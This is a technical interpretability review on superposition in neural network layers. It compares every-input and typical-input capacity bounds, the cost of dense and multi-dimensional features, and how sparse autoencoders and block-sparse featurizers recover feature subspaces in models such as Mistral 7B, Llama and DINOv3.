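The case for the mixed model therefore depends on predictions that follow from each part separately. Sun and colleagues' removal experiment already supports the prediction for the dense part. Reserving the right direction, but not a random one, should also make the sparse features more reproducible. Delisle and Tan tested this with crosscoders, a variant of the SAE that reconstructs two sets of activations at once. Reserving the right direction raised the share of the 50 most important latents that reappeared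 in another training run from 3–4% to 83–93%, while a random direction brought no comparable gain.

If features interfere constructively, a network should reconstruct a feature better in its usual context than alone, as Prieto and colleagues found for "Beatles". If variables occupy separate subspaces, replacing one should have a concentrated effect, as it did in Huang and Hahn's tests. We would expect neither result from a model with only independent sparse directions.

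The evidence for a predictable part is weaker. Lubana and colleagues split activations into slowly and quickly changing components and compared both with the latents. The predictable part had a similarity of 0.75 with the slow component and 0.18 with the fast one, compared with about 0.36 and 0.54 for ordinary SAEs. But the method constructs the predictable part by averaging over earlier tokens, which would make it change slowly in almost any sequence. A more informative test would be whether the predictable part occupies the same few dimensions in different texts, because only then could a layer reserve those dimensions for it.

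## Whether a capacity bound should hold for every input or for typical ones

Most of the guarantees so far hold for every input with at most k active features. For the example layer, such a guarantee gives no useful bound even without the dense features. Keeping the error below 0.5 with 20 active features requires an overlap of at most 0.025. At that overlap, the packing formula exp(dδ²/4) guarantees only about two directions (e^0.64), although the layer has room for 4096 orthogonal directions.

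A bound that guarantees nothing does not rule out every arrangement of features, but random directions do fail. Two random directions at this width typically overlap by 1/64, or about 0.016. A feature's 20 largest overlaps with the other million features average about 4.5 times that. An input that activates those 20 features with matching signs therefore produces interference of about 1.4, and activating only the seven with the largest overlaps is enough to reach 0.5.

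When the 20 features are not chosen for their overlaps, their interference is typically about 0.07, so an error of 0.5 is seven standard deviations out. Even with a million readouts, only about one input in a million produces such an error. The layer had no every-input guarantee even without the dense features, so their effect is on what it can do with typical inputs.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) compares the two standards in one model. Features are on or off, and a ReLU readout with a bias has to be positive for exactly the active ones. If each feature is on independently with the same probability, suitable directions work for up to about d/log N active features. If the readout has to work for every set of active features, random directions allow only about √(d/log N). Ignoring constants, these limits are 297 and 17 for the example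 layer, so its 20 active sparse features fall between them. The random model gives all features the same density, so it does not cover a mixture of dense and sparse features.

### A guarantee for inputs chosen in advance

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, proves a bound for a fixed support, meaning a set of active features chosen before the directions. The directions are random, the values lie between −1 and 1, and each readout uses the feature's own direction. All N readouts are then accurate with probability at least 1 − η if

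d ≥ 2k ln(2N/η) / ((1 − α)²ε²),

where α is the share of the tolerance ε set aside for noise. The width grows with k instead of k² because the overlaps have random signs and partly cancel. The sum of k such terms is of order √(k/d), whereas the every-input argument lets all k terms add up.

For the example layer without dense features or noise, a failure probability of 1% requires about 3,060 dimensions at a tolerance of one half, while the every-input formula requires 88,000. At the actual width of 4,096, the failure probability is at most 0.000015.

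This probability is over random draws of the directions, whereas a trained layer has one set of directions and many inputs. If the inputs come from any distribution that does not depend on the directions, averaging over them shows that the expected share of inputs on which the layer fails is also at most 0.000015. By Markov's inequality, at least 99% of draws then give a layer that fails on at most 0.15% of inputs.

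The noise must be independent of the directions and feature values, and its coordinates must be independent of each other, with mean zero and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Its permitted size shrinks as 1/√(log N). If interference and noise are each allowed a 1% failure probability in the example layer, about 14% of the tolerance is left for noise. For normal noise, that permits a standard deviation of about 0.011 per coordinate, or a total length of 0.7.

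The part of an activation that SAEs leave unexplained may well be longer than that. However, a fixed split of the tolerance is stricter than necessary, because the variances of independent noise and interference add, as Vompa notes. A remainder with a third as much energy as the sparse features would act like six or seven more active features, and about one input in 2,000 would produce an error. This estimate assumes independence, which is doubtful if the remainder contains features that the SAE missed.

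The proof treats active and inactive features separately. An inactive feature receives interference from all k active ones, which can cause a false positive, while an active feature receives interference from the other k − 1, which can cause a false negative. The difference in interference is small, but the example layer has nearly a million inactive features and only 20 active ones, so its bound for false positives is about 200,000 times its bound for false negatives.

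This imbalance makes the midpoint a poor threshold. If every active feature has the value one, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.56 lowers the bound on the total failure probability from 0.000015 to about 0.00000006.

Vompa also ran 40,000 trials for each combination of settings, with 2 to 24 active features, 512 to 4,096 total features and widths from 64 to 512. As failures became rarer, their rate approached the one predicted by a normal approximation. The comparison includes only settings with at least 100 failures, so it doesn't cover failure rates below 0.25%. The rates of one in a million quoted here are therefore extrapolations. The tests also used random directions, and Vompa acknowledges that the link to real language models is speculative.

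### A hundred features that are nearly always active

If 100 further features are in nearly every support, k rises from 20 to 120. The sufficient width rises by a factor of six, to about 18,300, whereas the width given by the every-input formula rises by a factor of 36. The layer still fails at 4096 dimensions. The bound on the failure probability exceeds one, which could just mean that the bound is loose, but the interference has a standard deviation of 0.17, so about 3,500 of the million readouts would be off by more than one half on a typical input.

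Vompa's proof also works if each active feature counts as its squared value, as in the energy formula, instead of as one. A hundred features that are always active at ±0.3 then add only 9 to the effective count, so about 4,400 dimensions are enough.

Reserving dimensions solves the problem for dense features of any size. A width of 100 + 3,060, or about 3,160, is then sufficient, and the layer is at least that wide.

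A bound for typical inputs needs the distribution of total energy across inputs, because the average energy of dense features does not determine how often readouts fail. With independent dense features, the example layer produces five to ten false alarms per input. If all 100 dense features are instead active together on the same 30% of inputs, the average energy and the mean squared interference stay the same, but those inputs have about 3,500 false alarms each, which raises the average over all inputs to about 1,000.

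### How the error criterion and the threshold change capacity

"Typical" can mean several things. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) works out the consequences for a layer that computes the AND of every pair of on-off features. The feature directions are random, and each input activates k features at random. For each pair, the layer adds the two features' readouts and compares the sum with a threshold. Without interference, the sum is 2 when both features are active and 0 or 1 otherwise, so the midpoint threshold is 1.5.

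The table gives the widths they derive when log k is much smaller than log N.

| Requirement | Midpoint threshold | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The share of wrong outputs tends to zero | d/k grows without limit | same |
| The probability of any wrong output tends to zero | 8k log N | 2k log N |
| The expected number of wrong outputs tends to zero | 16k log N | 4k log N |
| All outputs are correct on every input | order k² log N | not given |

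The share of wrong outputs is a very weak criterion, because nearly all pairs have no active member and are easy to get right. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, 85% of inputs produce at least one wrong output, but the expected share of wrong outputs is 7 × 10⁻²².

The expected number of errors can be large even when errors are rare, because errors occur together. An inactive feature with an unusually high readout can spoil its AND with many active features at once. Li and colleagues call the geometry of the expected count a ball and that of joint correctness a box. Each pair's interference is a separate random draw in the ball, whereas pairs in the box share feature readouts, which leaves fewer independent chances of an extreme value.

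The threshold matters because pairs with exactly one active member far outnumber pairs with two. In the example layer without dense features, Li and colleagues' one-gate formula gives about eight wrong ANDs per input at a threshold of 1.5 and about 0.04 at 1.6.

When single features are read on a typical input, the largest interference among N readouts is about √(2k log N/d). Keeping it below a threshold of one half allows about exp(d/(8k)) features. A threshold close to one allows about exp(d/(2k)), the fourth power of that number, provided that log k is negligible compared with log N. The guarantee for every input has an exponent of only d/(16k²).

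### Whether the assumption d/k → ∞ survives dense features

Some of these results assume that d/k grows without limit, where d is the width. Li and colleagues also consider a layer whose activation vectors include other content that the readouts do not target. If this content is Gaussian, independent of the features being read, and has average squared length v², the condition becomes that d/K grows without limit, where K = k + v². All the widths are multiplied by K/k, and the logarithms do not change. The best threshold also shifts, because it depends on the total interference.

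The assumption therefore holds if the energy of the dense features stays small compared with the width. In the example layer, the ratio of width to activity falls from 205 to 82 when the average dense energy is included, and to 34 when all dense features are active. These ratios are still large, but the capacity drops sharply because K is in the exponent.

| Content of the example layer | K | Sufficient width for a million features, 1% failure | Approximate capacity at width 4096, midpoint threshold |
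|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse features only | 20 | 3,060 | 10¹¹ |
| With average dense energy | 50 | 7,600 | 28,000 |
| With all dense features active | 120 | 18,300 | 71 |
| Dense features in reserved dimensions | 20 | 3,160 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |

The widths come from Vompa's bound and the capacities from exp(d/(8K)). The Gaussian model poorly describes a layer in which one direction holds most of the variance, a pattern Delisle and Tan found in several language models. Such a direction can make K comparable to d, but it takes up only one reserved dimension.

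### What the dimension of a feature costs

A bound that holds for every input must cover the case where a multi-dimensional feature's value vector points in the direction within its subspace that disturbs a given readout most. If the r-dimensional subspace is randomly oriented in a d-dimensional space, that direction overlaps the readout vector by about √(r/d). A value vector not chosen to maximize the disturbance overlaps it by about 1/√d, whatever r is. On typical inputs, the feature's interference with others therefore depends on its energy, not its dimension.

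A feature's dimension still affects how accurately the layer can read it. Each of the r coordinates has its own error, so the error vector is about √r times as long as the error in one coordinate. The next table compares the best every-input guarantees from earlier with the typical widths, which are calculated using a normal approximation and a 1% failure probability. It assumes a million features with 20 active, value vectors of length one and a tolerance of one half.

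| r | Typical inputs | Every input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,600 | 88,000 |
| 2 | 2,900 | 160,000 |
| 4 | 3,400 | 224,000 |
| 6 | 3,900 | 288,000 |

A million six-dimensional features thus fit into the example layer on typical inputs if the dense features are absent. They barely fit if 100 dimensions are reserved for the dense features.

### Which standard to use

The way models are trained is a reason to require a capacity bound to hold only for typical inputs. Training minimises an average loss, so an input affects the weights in proportion to how often it occurs. There are about 4 × 10¹⁰¹ ways to choose 20 active features from a million, and even a corpus of 10¹³ tokens contains almost none of them. The loss does not directly penalise errors on the rest.

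A network also has to handle combinations of features that were rare in training, such as Vompa's example of "Christmas in July". These combinations are not necessarily harmful, and the fixed-support bound covers them as long as nobody chose them because of how the directions overlap. But the bound assumes that the directions are random, whereas trained directions depend on which features occur together. Interference that helps in familiar contexts may therefore cause errors in unfamiliar ones.

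Monitoring is a better argument for a strict standard, but monitoring alone requires only a failure rate well below the frequency of the monitored event, not a guarantee for every input. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when the readout of one sparse feature exceeds one half in absolute value. In the example layer without reserved dimensions, this produces five to ten false alarms per million inputs. The feature is active on 20 per million, so between a fifth and a third of the alarms are false. If it were active on only one input in ten million, at least 98% would be false. With reserved dimensions, the layer's failure rate on typical inputs is already well below the frequency of the event.

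The every-input standard is relevant when there is an adversary, because someone who knows the feature directions can search for the worst combination. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) treats positive overlaps as the harmful kind because they can create spurious activations, so an attacker would look for those overlaps. In a random arrangement, seven suitable features would be enough to create a spurious activation. A bound that covers every combination does not account for whether any text activates those seven without also activating the feature being read.

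The every-input standard does not protect against an attacker who can change the activation vector directly. Adding a vector of length one half along a feature's direction shifts that feature's readout by one half. In the example layer, the added vector is about 11% of the typical length of the sparse part. The same attack works even if all features are at right angles, so more width does not prevent it.

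A bound that holds for typical inputs, with a stated input distribution and failure rate, is the better choice for estimating how many features a trained layer holds. A bound that holds for every input is appropriate when a safety claim covers inputs chosen by an adversary.

### A test on a trained layer

Given estimates of the feature directions and readout vectors, one can check the every-input standard without trying every combination of active features. For each readout bᵢ, the largest interference that 20 other features with values between −1 and 1 can cause is the sum of the 20 largest values of |bᵢ·aⱼ| over those features. For multi-dimensional features, the length of Vⱼᵀbᵢ replaces |bᵢ·aⱼ|.

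In a layer of width 4096 that passes this test at a tolerance of one half, the overlaps would be more even in size than those of random directions. If the readout vectors are the unit-length feature directions, each feature's 20 largest overlaps can average at most 0.025. The lower bound on total overlap requires a root mean square of at least 0.0156 over all pairs. The largest overlaps could therefore be only about 1.6 times the root mean square, compared with 4.5 times for random directions. Each feature would have fewer than 20 overlaps above 0.025, whereas with random directions it has about 110,000.

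One can test the standard for typical inputs by measuring interference on a large sample of real inputs, then again after shuffling each feature's values across inputs, which preserves each feature's density but removes the correlations between features. If interference is low in both cases, the feature directions work for typical combinations in general. If it is low only on real inputs, training has adapted the directions to the combinations in the data, and unfamiliar combinations are more likely to cause high interference.

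Counting failures gives little information when they are rare. Li and colleagues suggest instead recording the margin on each input, which is how far the closest readout is from the wrong side of the threshold. In their model, the distribution of margins near the critical width has a known form, so fitting it gives estimates of failure rates too low to observe. They propose comparing predicted and observed failures in small trained networks, where the features are known.

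In a language model, the features come from an SAE or a similar method, which limits what the every-input test can establish. Latents that cover the same circle overlap strongly and would immediately fail the test, so they have to be grouped into one subspace first. A layer could also pass wrongly because the SAE missed some features. A failure is inconclusive too if the interfering features never occur together. To confirm it, one would have to search for a text that activates them together and check whether the readout indicates a feature that the text does not contain.

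## Whether trained networks store multi-dimensional features in compact subspaces

A count of subspaces describes a real layer only if each multi-dimensional feature stays within a few fixed dimensions that barely overlap with those of other features. Several experiments suggest that a handful of features are compact, but there is much less evidence about overlap.

### Circles for days, months and years

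Engels and colleagues searched for multi-dimensional features in SAEs for every layer of GPT-2 small and for layers 8, 16 and 24 of Mistral 7B. They clustered the latents by cosine similarity and looked for irreducible shapes in the activations that each cluster reconstructed.

Researchers have found circles for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, and for days and months in Mistral 7B. The circles usually appear in the second and third principal components, because the first tracks how strongly the feature is active. That strength also sets the circle's radius, so the overall shape is closer to a cone, which spans three dimensions.

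Engels and colleagues spotted the GPT-2 circles by eye, then scored 1,000 clusters by multiplying the separability index by one minus the mixture index. The clusters for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. They ranked 8th, 105th and 12th when clusters were instead ordered by the worse of their positions on the two indices. The scores help to find candidates, but they provide no cut-off for counting multi-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues don't know whether the other high-scoring clusters are features they failed to interpret.

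To test whether models use these circles, they were given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and similar prompts about months. The table shows the number of correct answers.

| Model | Days (49 prompts) | Months (144 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would get 7 and 12 right, so GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the task.

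In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues changed the activation vector at the token that names the starting day or month. They fitted a linear map from the vector's five largest principal components to a circle, then moved the position on the circle to that of another day or month and set everything else in the vector to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the model's answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector, so two dimensions were enough to specify the day or month.

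The day may also be stored outside those two dimensions. Replacing all five principal components, which contain the circle, usually had less effect. This version left the rest of the vector unchanged, so a likely explanation is that the rest still carried information about the original day.

The plane from the SAE cluster also worked for changing the model's answer. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues subtracted the new answer's score from the original answer's score, so a negative value means that the new answer scored higher. The average was −2.01 with the SAE plane and −2.58 with a circle fitted directly to the activations. When they applied both layer-8 maps to layer 6, the SAE plane still gave −2.32, while the directly fitted circle gave 0.03. This is encouraging for subspace counting, because the clustering step did not use the task prompts and still found a plane that the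 model uses for the task.

Further tests with positions inside and outside the circle imply that Mistral 7B uses the angle to determine the day. Phrases such as "very late on Monday" lie closer to the next day on the circle, so the feature can take values between the seven days.

### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish several ways an SAE can represent a manifold that spans r dimensions. In capture, one fixed group of at most r latents reconstructs every point. Tiling uses more latents. It can take the form of shattering, where the latents divide the manifold into nearly separate pieces, or dilution, where many latents overlap and no group of r is enough.

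These cases differ in whether the latents are active together. Captured latents are active on the same inputs, shattered latents are active on different inputs, and dilution produces a mixture of both patterns.

Bhalla and colleagues first tested SAEs on 48 synthetic manifolds in 128 dimensions. The manifolds had eight shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, with six variants of each. Every input was the sum of points from four manifolds. The SAEs had 512 latents, of which between 3 and 25 could be active. For each manifold, the researchers selected the few latents whose directions fitted it best and measured how much of its variance those latents reconstructed.

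As the number of active latents grew, the SAEs moved from shattering to capture and then to dilution. Bhalla and colleagues report that capture was best at about four active latents. This is surprising because four manifolds together have 10.5 coordinates on average, too many for four latents to reconstruct. The latents separated most cleanly into one group per manifold when 8 to 16 were active, which better matches the number of coordinates.

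The synthetic test is also easier than a crowded layer would be, because the 48 manifolds together span at most 126 of the 128 available dimensions. By Bhalla and colleagues' definition, this is not superposition, although the randomly placed subspaces do overlap.

They then trained SAEs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has a width of 4096. They used five types of SAE (standard, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. Of the 25 SAEs they list, 16 passed their threshold of 85% explained variance. The test manifolds came from sets of texts in which one property varied. One set varied the temperature in "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside", and other sets covered ages, colours, days, years and places.

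On average across manifolds and SAEs, the explained variance kept rising until the number of latents was well above the manifold's dimension. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that these SAEs dilute the manifolds.

Part of the excess arises simply because latents usually can't have negative activations. Reaching every point in an r-dimensional space by adding non-negative multiples of fixed directions takes at least r + 1 directions, so even an ideal SAE would need three latents for a circle centred on zero. This would explain a small excess over r but not a large one.

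### Whether the network or the SAE spreads the feature

A diluted manifold could mean that the network spreads the feature over many dimensions, or that the SAE splits a compact feature into many latents. Bhalla and colleagues' plots of the raw activations favour the second explanation, because the first few principal components show the days in a circle and the temperatures along a curve.

These components also affect the model's output. Bhalla and colleagues kept enough of them to explain 90% of the variance and moved an activation step by step from the average for one value to the average for the next. The model's predictions changed smoothly, for example from Wednesday to Thursday.

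However, the plots show compactness only within one set of similar texts. The model might use different dimensions for temperature in a weather report than in a recipe. The compact result for the days is also partly guaranteed, because seven averages span at most six dimensions however the model stores them. The six-dimensional character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku is stronger evidence, because its 150 averages could have spanned up to 149 dimensions.

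Principal components can also miss small but useful parts of a feature. The five-component result in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B suggests that this happens with the days of the week.

Bhalla and colleagues found that different SAEs learned different latents but arranged the points on a given manifold in nearly the same way. This gives some further support to the view that the SAE causes the spreading, but the evidence is weaker than it seems because any SAE with a low reconstruction error has to preserve that arrangement.

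Another possibility is that the manifold for years combines several features. Most of the SAEs had some latents for the last digit, which activated every ten years, and others for the decade. If all years are equally common, the digit and the decade are independent, so Engels and colleagues' definition would split the year into at least two features, and separate latents would be correct.

It is more plausible that the days of the week and the character count are each a compact feature that the SAE splits. This may not be true of most features, because researchers chose these examples expecting a simple shape.

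How one groups latents also affects which features one finds. Bhalla and colleagues compared five similarity measures on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. Measures based on which latents are active together separated the three groups best, while cosine similarity between directions failed to separate them. Latents that capture a subspace can be at right angles to each other. The cosine-based search by Engels and colleagues may therefore favour manifolds that an SAE tiles finely and miss those whose subspace it captures.

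Bhalla and colleagues used joint activity to recover, without labels, the manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias from an SAE. They also found a new manifold for the degree of measurement error in scientific texts.

### Featurizers built from subspaces

A more direct approach is to decompose activations into subspaces. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) introduces block-sparse featurizers, which group directions into blocks of b. Two of the three versions use only the k most active blocks for each input. The coordinates within a block can be positive or negative, so two directions are enough to represent a circle.

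They trained 288 of these featurizers on the final layer of DINOv3, an image model from Meta, at a width of 768. Block sizes ranged from 1 to 32, where a size of 1 corresponds to an SAE.

Reconstruction improved with larger blocks, more blocks and more active blocks, so reconstruction quality was not enough to determine which block size describes the network best. Comparing models with the same number of active coordinates would not solve this problem, because an SAE can choose any kb latents, whereas a block-sparse featurizer has to choose them in groups of b. The SAE therefore has more freedom, even if the network does store features as subspaces.

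Fel and colleagues instead compared description length, the number of bits needed to specify the active blocks, their coordinates, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. Specifying what is active takes fewer bits when latents are grouped. Choosing 16 of 8,192 three-dimensional blocks takes 164 bits, compared with 497 for choosing 48 of 24,576 separate latents.

With 20% of the variance left unexplained, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions at every number of blocks and active blocks tested. But in these comparisons the SAE had only k active coordinates, while the blocks had kb. Although the description length accounts for the additional coordinates, a stricter test would compare the best block-sparse featurizer with the best SAE of any size.

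Fel and colleagues estimated how many dimensions the blocks used by calculating their stable rank, the total variance divided by the largest variance along any one direction. The average settled near three, even for blocks with 16 dimensions.

A feature with a stable rank of about three can need more than three dimensions. In InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network from Google, Fel and colleagues found a 16-dimensional block that represents curves of all orientations. Individual neurons and SAE latents each respond to a narrow range of orientations. The block's first three frequencies account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. Each frequency takes two dimensions, so six dimensions account for 89%. If both dimensions of each frequency have equal variance, the stable rank is 3.4 and the participation ratio is about five.

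In Fel and colleagues' test on synthetic data with known manifolds, the best-matching block explained 93 to 97% of a manifold's variance on average, compared with 53% for an SAE. Much of this gap comes from scoring the SAE on a single latent, which cannot reproduce a circle.

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) made a fairer comparison in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*. Their data contained 64 line segments and 64 curved manifolds in 128 dimensions. Each curved manifold spans at least two dimensions, so this test does involve superposition. They matched the number of parameters and grouped the SAE's latents after training. The table shows the average share of variance that the best-matching unit recovered.

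| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, latents grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping after training closes most of the gap when features are independent and somewhat less of it when they are correlated.

### Features that split across blocks

Block-sparse featurizers don't reliably assign one block to each feature. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten that differed only in random seed. Each feature was recovered by a single block in at least one run, but in other runs some features split, usually across two blocks. Changing the number of blocks to 128 or 512 did not prevent the splitting. When eight blocks could be active instead of four, every feature split.

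Unlike the tiling in SAEs, where features cover different regions of a manifold, these splits tend to produce two blocks that cover different dimensions of it. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training and measured overlap as the sum of squared cosines between the two subspaces. This overlap rose to about 0.3, twice the level for random pairs, and then fell until the blocks were almost orthogonal. A sum of 0.3 corresponds to a value between 0.32 and 0.55 for δ, the overlap used in the packing bounds.

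Low overlap between blocks therefore doesn't show that they represent separate features. Researchers who counted the two halves of a split feature separately would overestimate the number of features and underestimate their dimensions and overlap. Fel and colleagues expect features that are active together to overlap little, since overlap causes interference, but this argument is theoretical.

Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced splitting with a new selection rule. After an initial period of training, a block can't be active if it overlaps too much with a more strongly active block. This forces each competing block to reconstruct the feature on its own. The share of manifolds recovered well rose from 77% to 90% on the correlated data. But the rule is unsuitable for measuring how much a network's features overlap, because discouraging overlap can change the result.

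Block sizes are not a reliable guide to feature dimensions either. In one case, a three-dimensional block represented three separate one-dimensional features. Jerpelea and Ananthram also tried mixing one-, two- and three-dimensional blocks, but training did not match the blocks to features of the same dimension, even though the correct assignment would have had a lower loss. In the image models DINOv3 and CLIP, most of the features they examined were split among several blocks.

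In *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026), object labels help keep related information in one block. Chang and Krutsylo used the outlines of labelled objects in photographs to initialise and train 75 blocks on DINOv3. A language model that was not told which method produced each block judged whether the block's strongest responses in different images shared a specific meaning. It found a shared meaning in 93.4% of comparisons, against 67.9% for a featurizer trained with the same object-related losses but without GGF's initialisation and adaptive weighting.

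The method also helped with object categories left out of the guidance. The best single block for each of these categories detected it in 66.1% of the image sections that contained it, compared with 59.2% for the other featurizer. Both had false-positive rates of about 5%.

Because both methods analyse the same network, the difference shows that training choices affect how a featurizer divides information among blocks. But even the better method missed a third of the image sections. Detecting an object is also a weaker test than recovering its full subspace, and an object category may combine many features.

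All the results for block-sparse featurizers on real networks come from image models. Fel and colleagues suspect that the method, if applied directly to language, would poorly match how language models represent concepts.

### What a capacity estimate still needs

Applying the subspace bounds to a layer requires the number of multi-dimensional features, their dimensions, their overlaps and how many are active at once. The experiments on language models give dimensions for a few selected features, but not the other quantities for a whole layer. The following procedure could supply all four.

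1. Train several featurizers on the same layer with different random seeds. Group units that are active together into candidate features, and keep the groups that recur. If two runs find 600 and 500 features with 300 in common, the capture–recapture method from ecology estimates a total of 600 × 500/300 = 1,000. This is probably too low, because both runs are more likely to find common features.
2. Collect each feature's contributions in many kinds of text and count the principal components needed for a chosen accuracy. To check the result, take two texts that differ only in this feature and swap those components between them. If swapping the whole activation vector has a clearly larger effect, the feature uses more dimensions.
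3. Compute the overlap δ for every pair of features. At a width of 4096, two random planes typically overlap by about 0.03 and two random six-dimensional subspaces by about 0.06. Pairs well above these values deserve a closer look, especially if the two features are often active together.
4. Count the active features on each input and report the full distribution, not just the average.

The procedure needs calibration because featurizers split some features, merge others and miss some entirely. One could add artificial features with known subspaces and densities to real activations and repeat the analysis. The share of these recovered intact would show how far to trust the count, and any that were split would show how much the method underestimates the features' dimensions and overlaps.

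Whether packing matters for these features depends on their total number of dimensions. A layer with 4096 dimensions could give a dozen six-dimensional features their own orthogonal subspaces using 72 dimensions, and even 400 such features would need 2,400. Packing would become unavoidable only if the features' dimensions, together with those reserved for dense features, exceeded the layer's width.
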